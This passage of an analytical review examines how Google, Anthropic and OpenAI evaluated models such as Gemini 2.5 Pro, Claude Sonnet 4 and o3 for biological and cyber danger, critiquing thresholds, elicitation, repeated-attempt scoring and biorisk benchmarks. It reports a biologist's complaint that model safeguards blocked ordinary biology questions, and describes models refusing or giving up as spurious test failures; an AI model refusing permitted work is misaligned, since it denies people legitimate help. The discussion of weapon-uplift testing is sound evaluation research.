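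The determination seems to rest mainly on other evidence. Experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They found the answers were often more accurate and detailed than earlier models' answers, and in some areas potentially easier to act on, but the model did not get the experts through all the key bottlenecks. These findings are a real reason for the conclusion, and Stein-Perlman passed over them rather quickly. But Google gave no counts or examples, so outsiders have to take the experts' summary on trust.

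The reason also fits the threshold poorly, because a model could give an attacker significant help without getting the attacker completely through every difficult stage. Google acknowledged that Gemini might lower barriers at several stages and that it added something to what a person could find by searching. Google needed to explain why this help was not "significant", but didn't. It did say that the model had stayed below an internal alert threshold, which it sets well below the danger level as a safety buffer. This is less reassuring because Google didn't say where the alert threshold was.

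### Claude Sonnet 4: thresholds that are hard to interpret

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It gave Opus 4 the stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution but kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, saying that Sonnet 4's results were below the ASL-3 "thresholds of concern". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how one internal team wrote up the test results, another criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic did not explain how these two got from the results to the decision, or which tests mattered most.

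Anthropic published more danger scores than the other two companies, so the flaws in its scores are easier to see. Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd. The first comes from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude's help. Anthropic had decided that the extra risk would be significant if Claude multiplied people's scores by 5 or raised them by 0.8, presumably 80 percentage points. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

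People without Claude scored 25% on average. Even a perfect score would have been only four times that, or 75 percentage points higher, so no model could have reached either threshold for significant risk.

People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times by Anthropic's calculation, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times. Both uplifts are below 2.8, but Anthropic judged Opus 4's too close to rule out the danger. That was cautious, but it means the 2.8 threshold didn't decide the result by itself, and Anthropic didn't say how far below 2.8 an uplift must be to rule out the danger.

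The uncertainty is large too. Anthropic gave the average without Claude as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error, the true average could be 15%, which would make Sonnet 4's 42% an uplift of exactly 2.8 times. However, every participant made critical mistakes, which supports Anthropic's conclusion.

The other score that Stein-Perlman called absurd is for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten experts on at least 27 of them. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 each beat the experts on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold of concern. But two equally good experts would each beat the other on about half of the questions, so a score of 17 suggests that the models were roughly as good as the experts. Anthropic used the model's score to estimate how well a novice would do with the model's help,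 which implies that such a novice would already be about level with an expert on this test. However, Anthropic added that the human grading made the test unreliable.

Two tests that Stein-Perlman's post does not discuss are even harder to reconcile with the determination. They required the model to work through a realistic process for acquiring a pathogen, including the laboratory steps. Under Anthropic's scheme, a score below 50% was a rule-out, a score above 80% was a sign that the model needed ASL-3 protections, and anything in between required additional evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, too high for a rule-out, but in reporting these scores Anthropic noted only that the model remained below 80%.

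The additional evaluation may have been the uplift trial, or a three-day exercise in which biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models. The specialists found Sonnet 4 somewhat more helpful than earlier models in parts of the process, but not by enough to increase harm. This finding is probably the best evidence for Anthropic's decision, but the tests as a whole gave conflicting results. On a set of multiple-choice virology questions, Sonnet 4 exceeded the score Anthropic had set as a sign of danger, which was the average expert's 22.1%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also exceeded it, and Anthropic considered the test saturated.

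Anthropic relied heavily on comparisons between models. Stein-Perlman observed that Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. Anthropic also said that Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on Sonnet 3.7, which it had released under ASL-2, but that argument depends on whether its determination for Sonnet 3.7 was sound.

### OpenAI's hacking challenges

Companies often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. OpenAI gave two main reasons for rating o3 below High in cybersecurity. The model had not done well enough on professional-level challenges, and it could not complete an attack on a simulated network unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution. Stein-Perlman replied that Deep Research had scored 70% on the professional challenges without using the internet, and that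 OpenAI had not said what score would indicate danger.

The figure of 70% is doubtful. In the text of the Deep Research card, OpenAI gave the released model's score as 70% with internet access and 47% without. With internet access, the model had often found published solutions to the challenges. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate for a single try at the professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. Stein-Perlman may have meant a research version without the safety training, which OpenAI also tested, using settings tuned by hand for the tests without internet access. Stein-Perlman could instead have used o3's own score, which was 59% on the professional challenges with 12 attempts at each and no internet access.

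He was right that OpenAI did not publish the danger score. The company wrote that Deep Research's results, including the 70%, passed its threshold for medium risk but not for high risk. So it had a threshold for high risk, and if that threshold was a share of professional challenges, it was above 70%.

But Stein-Perlman did not answer OpenAI's other reason, the results on simulated networks, which are better evidence. One network imitated a small online shop. The other had only two machines, and OpenAI had deliberately made it easier. No model completed an attack on either network, even with hints and 12 attempts. Righetti had wanted this kind of evidence, in which models fail an easy test. But one model came fairly close. On the easier network, o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, reached every milestone without help and failed only to exploit the final flaw.

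The networks don't cover the whole threshold, because a model that can't run an entire attack could still reach High by automating the exploitation of software flaws. Outside evidence from the security company Pattern Labs partly fills this gap. It gave o3 a separate set of challenges, some of which involved finding and exploiting flaws. The model solved 7 of the 13 medium challenges and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI also had a good reason not to treat a high capture-the-flag score as proof of danger, since the player gets a hint about how to begin. OpenAI's conclusion about cyber was much better supported than its conclusion about biology.

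### Gemini and Claude Opus 4 in cyber

Stein-Perlman accepted that Gemini's cyber results were low enough to suggest that Google's conclusion was right. He objected only that the company had not said what its thresholds were or what would change its mind. Google had defined its danger levels in words, such as a model that helps attackers cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, but had not said what test score would correspond to that level.

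On Google's new set of cyber challenges, the model solved 4 of the 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced professional. Google said that the model had passed the alert threshold for this danger level, and that a revised model might reach the level itself within months. A score of 4 therefore seems to have been enough to set off the alert but not enough to count as dangerous, and readers had no way to know whether 6 or 10 would be. Google could fairly easily disclose this.

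Google's reasoning looks weaker for its other cyber threshold, which concerns making attacks on organisations with limited security drastically cheaper, for instance by fully automating them. On an older set of challenges, Gemini solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard. Google relied on Gemini's failures on the hard ones because it considered only the hardest challenges representative of real attacks. But breaking into a poorly defended organisation may not require an experienced professional's skills.

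For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named two sets of network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. In one set, Opus 4 solved the single easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. For the other set, three simulated networks, Stein-Perlman found only a statement that Opus 4 had achieved "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so he inferred that Opus 4's performance must be high.

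A score on a simulated network would give an attacker nothing useful, so secrecy doesn't explain why Anthropic left it out. Still, the missing score doesn't show that the determination was wrong. Passing all three networks would mean little if they were easy, and Opus 4 had failed two of the three medium challenges in the other set. Anthropic also gave part of the reasoning Stein-Perlman wanted, writing that consistent success at exploiting running programs was probably the minimum a model would need to help meaningfully with real attacks. But that remark was about different challenges from the ones Anthropic had called key.

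### Replies and doubts

Stein-Perlman asked companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, unlike improving elicitation or finding a way to hold companies to account. No one commenting under his post replied on behalf of a developer.

A developer could have replied that no single score was meant to decide the matter. OpenAI described its marks as indicators, and when a model reached or came close to one, the Safety Advisory Group analysed the data further before choosing a risk level. This is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, but it makes the group's reasoning the basis for the determination, and Stein-Perlman could not find that reasoning in the reports.

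One commenter, Noosphere89, defended setting very high score thresholds for danger. Noosphere89 argued that models do better on current tests than in real work, because the tests don't require them to remember much over a long project or to keep learning. That would be a reasonable argument for a threshold like 27 out of 33, but it assumed that current tests are almost worthless as measures of capability, and in that case a low score couldn't rule out a danger either. Noosphere89 also could not see why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as not.

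Another commenter, sanxiyn, wrote that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws and that disclosure was under way. If so, Anthropic's tests had underestimated the model, but sanxiyn gave no details that anyone could check.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Nick Laing replied to Stein-Perlman that companies had no reason to be candid. He saw the reports mostly as a way to show the public and shareholders that a company was thinking about safety, though he was somewhat reassured that outsiders can test the public models. The reports don't entirely fit this view, since a company that only wanted to reassure people would hardly have volunteered that its model was close to a danger threshold or had set off an internal alert. Public models also refuse some requests, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check than Laing suggested.

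In a comment under his own post, Stein-Perlman said he didn't know whether any of this mattered. He did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. The reports he reviewed contain some evidence against this. Google responded to its cyber alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and Anthropic strengthened Opus 4's protections once it could no longer rule out the danger. But outsiders can't tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway.

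By late August 2025, all three developers and Elon Musk's xAI were saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, as he noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. In September he stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch, saying he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

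## Low scores from weak test set-ups: disputes over elicitation

Stein-Perlman's June 2025 review also accused companies of underestimating their models through poor elicitation, meaning that they failed to draw out the models' full ability. A low score supports ruling out a capability only if a determined user could not get a much higher score, and users can keep improving their methods long after the developer finishes testing.

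Stein-Perlman's most extreme example was Meta. After models scored low on its own cyber tests, Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. When other researchers reran the tests and let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Meta left these techniques out of the next version of its tests too, but listed their absence as a limitation.

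### Failures that a user could fix

In March 2024, METR (2024) published guidelines for deciding which failures count against a model. It called a failure "spurious" if a bug fix, a better prompt or a little extra training would remove it. For example, a model may refuse on ethical grounds, put its answer in the wrong format, wrongly insist that it can't use the internet, or give up with most of its budget left. Testers can also cause spurious failures, for example if their software cuts off the instructions or stops the run too early. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix.

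METR wanted testers to fix spurious failures and rerun the task, or else count it as a success. It also wanted them to try to fix real failures, but only on separate practice tasks, so that they didn't tailor the set-up to the test. At the end, testers would declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team would try to improve it. METR described these recommendations as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

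METR had trouble meeting this standard itself. In September 2024, it found that o1-preview did no better on its autonomy and AI research tasks than the best public model it had tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. Small changes to the software around the model had raised its performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR didn't present the low score as proof that the model couldn't do more.

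Developers sometimes have good reasons for a restricted set-up. For security reasons, Google did not let Gemini 2.5 Pro use the internet in its hacking and AI research tests. Internet access can also inflate a score, as it did when OpenAI's Deep Research found published solutions to hacking challenges. But an attacker will have the internet, so evaluators need to allow for that when they interpret an offline score.

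Outsiders often can't work out how much to allow for weak elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet all three listed the elicitation conditions poorly.

### Counting repeated attempts

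Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A tester who allows one attempt could therefore report 10% for the same model and task that another tester, who counts any success in ten attempts, scores at 65%.

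The formula overstates the gain if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason. A model that lacks a necessary fact will probably lack it on the tenth attempt too. An average of 10% across many tasks may also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case the score would still be 10% after ten attempts.

Scoring a model on its best attempt is realistic when the user can recognise that attempt and failed attempts take little time and do little harm. A programmer can run the code, and a hacker knows when an attack has worked, although the defenders of a well-protected network may notice the first few failures. A novice with ten laboratory protocols can't tell which one is right and might need weeks to try each. On a multiple-choice test, the best of ten attempts is close to meaningless, because with five options per question, random guessing would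 produce the right answer at least once on 89% of the questions.

Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. It reasoned, in a passage Stein-Perlman quoted, that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". By February 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic was using averages instead.

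Anthropic aimed to rule out that Sonnet 3.7 could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. One test had 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. Anthropic set the danger threshold at an average pass rate of 50%. Over 20 attempts, the model solved an average of 9.65 problems, or 23%.

That average isn't enough to work out how the model would have done under the old rule. If it had a 23% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 93% of them at least once in ten attempts, but it would have stayed at about 23% if it solved the same few problems every time and no others. Anthropic had enough attempts to calculate the real figure.

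Anthropic can reply that its threshold was about doing most such tasks "reliably", which an average measures better than the best of ten attempts. A 50% score would also be a rather low threshold for danger if the model had ten attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him and that he couldn't yet state the opposing view properly. However, Anthropic's cyber tests for the same model counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 5 to 30 attempts. A research team can run ten attempts and keep the code that works, just as a hacker may need only one success.

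Another of Anthropic's tests allowed for this by setting a lower threshold for concern, a 20% success rate. The model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 trials about a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that Sonnet 3.7 is below the threshold.

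### The RE-Bench discrepancy

Stein-Perlman's main evidence against Anthropic came from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks. In one, the model has to speed up a training program without changing the result. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the poor but working solution it starts with, and 1 if it matches an expert's solution.

Anthropic ran four of the seven tasks, on which Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.24. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 from the previous model, commonly called Sonnet 3.6, while METR had already got 0.51 from that model on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. If METR's set-up was better, Anthropic's low score for Sonnet 3.7 is weak evidence of what the newer model could do.

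Anthropic had written in the system card that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should have mentioned METR's result and explained how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation and how much from the way each side calculated its score. He also noticed that Anthropic had run one of the tasks only four times, even though the results varied a lot between trials. But he conceded that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

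That concession matters because METR's standard method gives credit for the best of several runs. Google later described how it applied the method to Gemini. It assumed a total time budget of 32 hours, which allowed 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. It then repeatedly drew that number of runs at random from its results and took the best score in each sample. For one task Google used the average instead, because the model has no access to its own score on that task and so couldn't pick its best run.

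If METR's 0.51 was a best-of-several score and Anthropic's 0.21 was an average, the gap could exist even with identical prompts and tools, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's elicitation was poor. But a reader of Anthropic's card could still greatly underestimate what several attempts would achieve. METR also has less reason than a developer to prefer a low score, since it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies supply access and tokens.

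### Google DeepMind's rescoring

The way a score is calculated can change it considerably. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench as its only test of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could automate AI research, and at first reported a score of about 0.15. In May 2025, Google updated the model card with a score of 0.73 for the same model, "recalculated using METR's methodology". The new score was nearly five times the old one, a bigger difference than the one between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6.

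Google corrected the chart and the summary table but left its argument unchanged. It still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and still cited the model's "poor median performance" to argue that the model probably couldn't speed up AI research substantially. Both descriptions of performance may have been accurate, because taking the best of several runs doesn't change the average or the median. But a company that wants to automate research can run the model many times and keep the best result, so a poor median is weak evidence that the model couldn't speed up research substantially.

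Google later offered a better argument, one that doesn't depend on a low score. It wrote that Gemini's best runs had scored 50% to 125% as high as the best human solutions, which was still below its alert threshold. Google had set that threshold above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so it expected AI systems to match people on them early. It didn't say what score would have set off the alert.

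Google was also inconsistent in its own documents about how many attempts Gemini got. When advertising Gemini's coding ability in the performance section of the same model card, Google had it produce several solutions on a coding benchmark and choose between them using its own judgement. The original score on the danger test reflected a typical single run.

Testers can no longer use RE-Bench to rule out the capability it measures in the best models, however they score it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for the earlier Opus 4.5 on a pass/fail version of the benchmark.

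### Testing with and without refusals

A test that counts refusals as wrong answers is a poor basis for concluding that a model lacks a capability, because an attacker might get around the refusals with a clever prompt, retrain the model or steal it.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should publish test results from both before and after safety training. The earlier tests show what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the later ones whether the safeguards work. The paper found that OpenAI had reported both for o1. It also found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term or reporting results for the finished models, and that Google had reported results only for the finished version of Gemini 1.5.

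Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safety training, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the mild questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A tester who used only the dangerous versions and counted refusals as failures would have concluded that o1 knew much less than GPT-4o.

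A version that doesn't refuse can still underperform if it missed later training that improved the public model. On ProtocolQA, for example, the final public version of o1-preview scored higher than the research version without safety training. Testers can guard against this by running both versions and using the higher score, as METR's guidelines recommend. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic ran its cyber tests on both versions and its biology tests on a version without safeguards when one was available.

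### How scores grow with the computing budget

The budget for a test is usually a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how much this limit affects scores. It tested six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when they ran short of working memory they could replace earlier work with a summary. The table gives the average gain in score from the larger budget compared with the usual one.

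| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
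| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are less surprising than they look, because the usual token budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. HealthBench is better evidence that extra tokens sometimes don't help, since its budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath gain is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

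The cybersecurity results matter most for danger tests. McFadyen and colleagues also used the institute's earlier data on ten models and 71 hacking challenges. At 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, the researchers' threshold for improvement. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A developer who stops such a test earlier can't treat the score as the limit of what the model can do.

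Some of these gains depend on help that a real user wouldn't have. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the models whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. For most hacking tasks, the feedback is realistic because an attacker can tell whether an attack worked.

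Other studies found less benefit from larger budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different token limits on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's results. The model may have been wasting its tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but very unevenly. Most models stopped improving after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after more than 800. On a defensive security benchmark, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

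Extra computing also has limits in AI research. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents whose task was to train other models. More tokens improved results on easier tasks, but on harder ones the agents mostly used them to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. A low score on such a task may therefore be a real failure in METR's sense, which a larger token budget alone wouldn't fix.

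These differences make it hard to correct an old score by adding a standard allowance for a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the whole curve of scores against the amount of computing used. Developers could then check the scores at the budget they expect an attacker to have, whether that is a criminal with little money or a government. They also found that with large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks, so a budget limit that was adequate for one model may miss more of what its successor can do.

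## Whether the biology tests measure the danger the thresholds describe

Even if a developer draws out a model's full ability, the model's score on a biology test may be weak evidence of whether it could help somebody make a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025) examined this problem for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

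The study covers eight developers. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any biology tests on their models, and Meta had given almost no details of its tests. So the study is mostly about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

Ho and Berg counted a test as a benchmark if it consisted of closed-ended questions that a computer could mark. By that definition, benchmarks made up 4 of Anthropic's 10 biology tests for Claude Opus 4 (40%), 2 of OpenAI's 4 for o3 (50%) and 4 of Google DeepMind's 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran the same number of benchmarks, but Anthropic's share is lower because it also ran six tests of other kinds, such as its uplift trial, while Google DeepMind ran only one.

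Three public benchmarks came up most often. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. LAB-Bench includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, two of the tests that Righetti had examined for o1-preview. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry.

Ho and Berg trusted the virology test most, because its questions require practical knowledge of how to make animal viruses. They thought less of ProtocolQA, since a real attacker could look up the correct versions of its faulty protocols. The WMDP questions often reminded them of a science quiz.

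In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on such benchmarks. By mid-2025 they had overtaken the experts on most of them and were approaching perfect scores. Ho and Berg made an exception for the virology test, where the best model scored only 43.8%, and thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to call it saturated. But they and Anthropic seem to have meant different things by "saturated". A score of 43.8% leaves plenty of room to measure further improvement. It is also about twice what virologists average on questions from their own specialties, so the test could no longer support the rule-out Anthropic needed.

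A low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but Ho and Berg found a high score "highly ambiguous" because the questions leave out much of what happens in a laboratory. The virology test's makers don't claim to know what a high score means either; Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *SecureBio AI* that the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk "remains an open question".

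### The fivefold uplift threshold

Developers described most of their other tests so briefly that Ho and Berg had to take the results largely on trust. Their main example was the fivefold uplift threshold in Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Stein-Perlman had called this threshold absurd. People averaged 25% without Claude, and five times that is 125%. Ho and Berg were more cautious than he was, because Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores and the marking scheme might allow more than 100%.

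Anthropic had also expressed the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that meant 80 percentage points, the score with Claude would be 105%, which doesn't match the first figure. Ho and Berg suggested that Anthropic had divided the gain by the score with Claude, which gives (125 − 25)/125 = 0.8. This formula always turns a multiplier of m into a raw uplift of 1 − 1/m, so the two figures express the same threshold. Readers shouldn't have to work this out themselves. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy about biology tests is reasonable, but knowing the range of a score would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

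A multiplier also depends heavily on the baseline. With the 25% average that Anthropic reported, a fivefold uplift would require an impossible score of 125%. But if the 13 points Anthropic gave with that figure are a margin of error, the true average could be as low as 12%. A fivefold uplift would then require only 60%, which is less than people with Claude Opus 4 averaged, so Opus 4 would already have passed the threshold.

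### Why Epoch still thought Anthropic's precaution justified

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in giving Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

These positions are compatible because Anthropic only had to decide whether it could still rule out the danger, not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. The model did well on tests that cover a decent part of the path to a weapon, and nobody had tested the physical obstacles that might have made those results harmless. Ho and Berg thought the danger was plausible on this evidence, and a plausible danger can't be ruled out.

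The argument is sound, but it would justify the same precaution for many other models. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, and OpenAI had rated o4-mini below its High threshold. If written tests can rule out danger only when a model scores low, they can't rule it out for any later model that beats the experts, however little that model would help an amateur in practice. Ho and Berg thought progress would probably require physical trials, but warned that these could overstate or understate the danger. A trial that supplies a working laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, while one that lasts a few weeks gives participants less time, and probably less motivation, than a real attacker would have.

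### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, a term people use for different things. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, like the muscle memory for using a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge consists of tricks that nobody has written down but somebody could. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across people with different specialties. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help little with the somatic kind but thought they might lower the barriers that the other two create.

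OpenAI's test of "tacit knowledge" is multiple choice, so it can only cover what people can put into words. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model the company compared in August 2025 beat the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates on this test. That result matters if the obstacle is learning unwritten tricks, but the test doesn't measure hands-on skills such as pipetting.

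Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, accused developers of citing tacit knowledge, meaning skills nobody can put into words, to dismiss a real danger. They argued that safety assessments wrongly assume weapons development requires such skills, and that benchmarks overlook how AI can help skilled people as well as novices. Both wrote for RAND, which published the final version on December 31, 2025.

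Brent and McKelvey's first piece of evidence is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who made explosives for his 2011 attack without any real scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, recounts that he relied on online sources, fixed unexpected problems as they arose and wrote up his work as a guide for others. Brent and McKelvey judged his chemistry to be more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. For their second piece of evidence, they questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate.

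Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without an apprenticeship. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. It is also weak support for a warning about AI, because he had only the internet. If the internet was enough, the barrier is low, but a model may add little. The conversations about poliovirus are evidence about the quality of the instructions, but they don't show whether a novice could follow them, which is the point in dispute.

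The accusation fits OpenAI's 2024 ratings well, because OpenAI had ruled out a high rating for o1-preview and o1 on the grounds that models cannot replace hands-on skills. It fits Anthropic much less well. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) describes a 2024 pilot trial in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, though a trial with eight people and easy procedures could not provide much more than a hint.

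### The case that the danger is overstated

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, takes the opposite view to Brent and McKelvey. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argued that people have made the same prediction about every new biotechnology since the 1980s, and that written instructions have never been the main obstacle.

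Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff took five years to produce it. They overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment and conditions took three more years of experiments. She also objects that current assessments concentrate on the first stage, obtaining the agent, although a weapon also requires production, stabilisation and a means of spreading it. A novice can't spot the errors in a model's advice, and each of these later stages brings new chances for error.

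This is good evidence that a correct protocol is not a finished weapon, but it is less clear how far it applies to the people the thresholds describe. Stepnogorsk had to produce enough anthrax for war, and anthrax does not spread from person to person. A small group with a contagious virus would not need to produce that much. The Soviet scientists also had nobody to ask between visits, whereas a model can answer questions all day, though it can't watch someone's hands as they work.

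Other sceptics stress equipment. Virologists whom Ho and Berg cite point out that the necessary laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that automation and outsourcing may remove the equipment bottleneck, and that some knowledge, such as of weaknesses in DNA order screening, helps people get around it. Anthropic similarly pointed to cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised kits. Equipment is also no obstacle for the many people who already work in suitable laboratories, so what a model adds to their knowledge matters more.

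In June 2026, an anonymous biologist criticized Anthropic more broadly in a guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist complained that the safeguards on the company's Fable 5 model blocked even simple biology questions, including ones about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and feared that Anthropic's warnings would lead to harsh regulation of the whole field. The biologist also argued that intelligence alone cannot speed up biology very much, because researchers have to learn from slow experiments on real organisms. For example, the biologist argued that nobody can find a perfect drug for a disease just by thinking, even though one may exist among the 10^60 or so possible drug-like molecules.

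This is a reasonable argument about drugs, the biologist's main subject. It also applies to novel weapons, since somebody designing a new pathogen would have to test it. It is weaker for known weapons, because other people have already done the slow experiments and the attacker only has to repeat a result. The argument also weakens the essay's complaint, because if experiments are the real limit, restricting the models harms medical research less than the biologist fears.

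The biologist also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could inspect its danger tests, and so examined BioMysteryBench, a bioinformatics benchmark Anthropic had released, to judge the quality of its work. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, though the genes were from a mouse. Another listed a sample as contaminated with one microbe, though its DNA matched a different one. The biologist spent about an hour on the first checks, partly with OpenAI's Codex, and admitted that some of the criticisms might be wrong. If they are right, they are embarrassing for Anthropic, but a wrong answer key usually causes correct answers to be marked as errors, so similar mistakes in the danger tests would tend to make the models look less capable than they are.

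Ho and Berg had made the same complaint about secrecy a year earlier, but they concluded that the uncertainty justified a precaution. The biologist thought that anyone who wants restrictions has to prove the danger first. Better tests would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because it is partly about whether taking an unnecessary precaution is worse than missing a real danger.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

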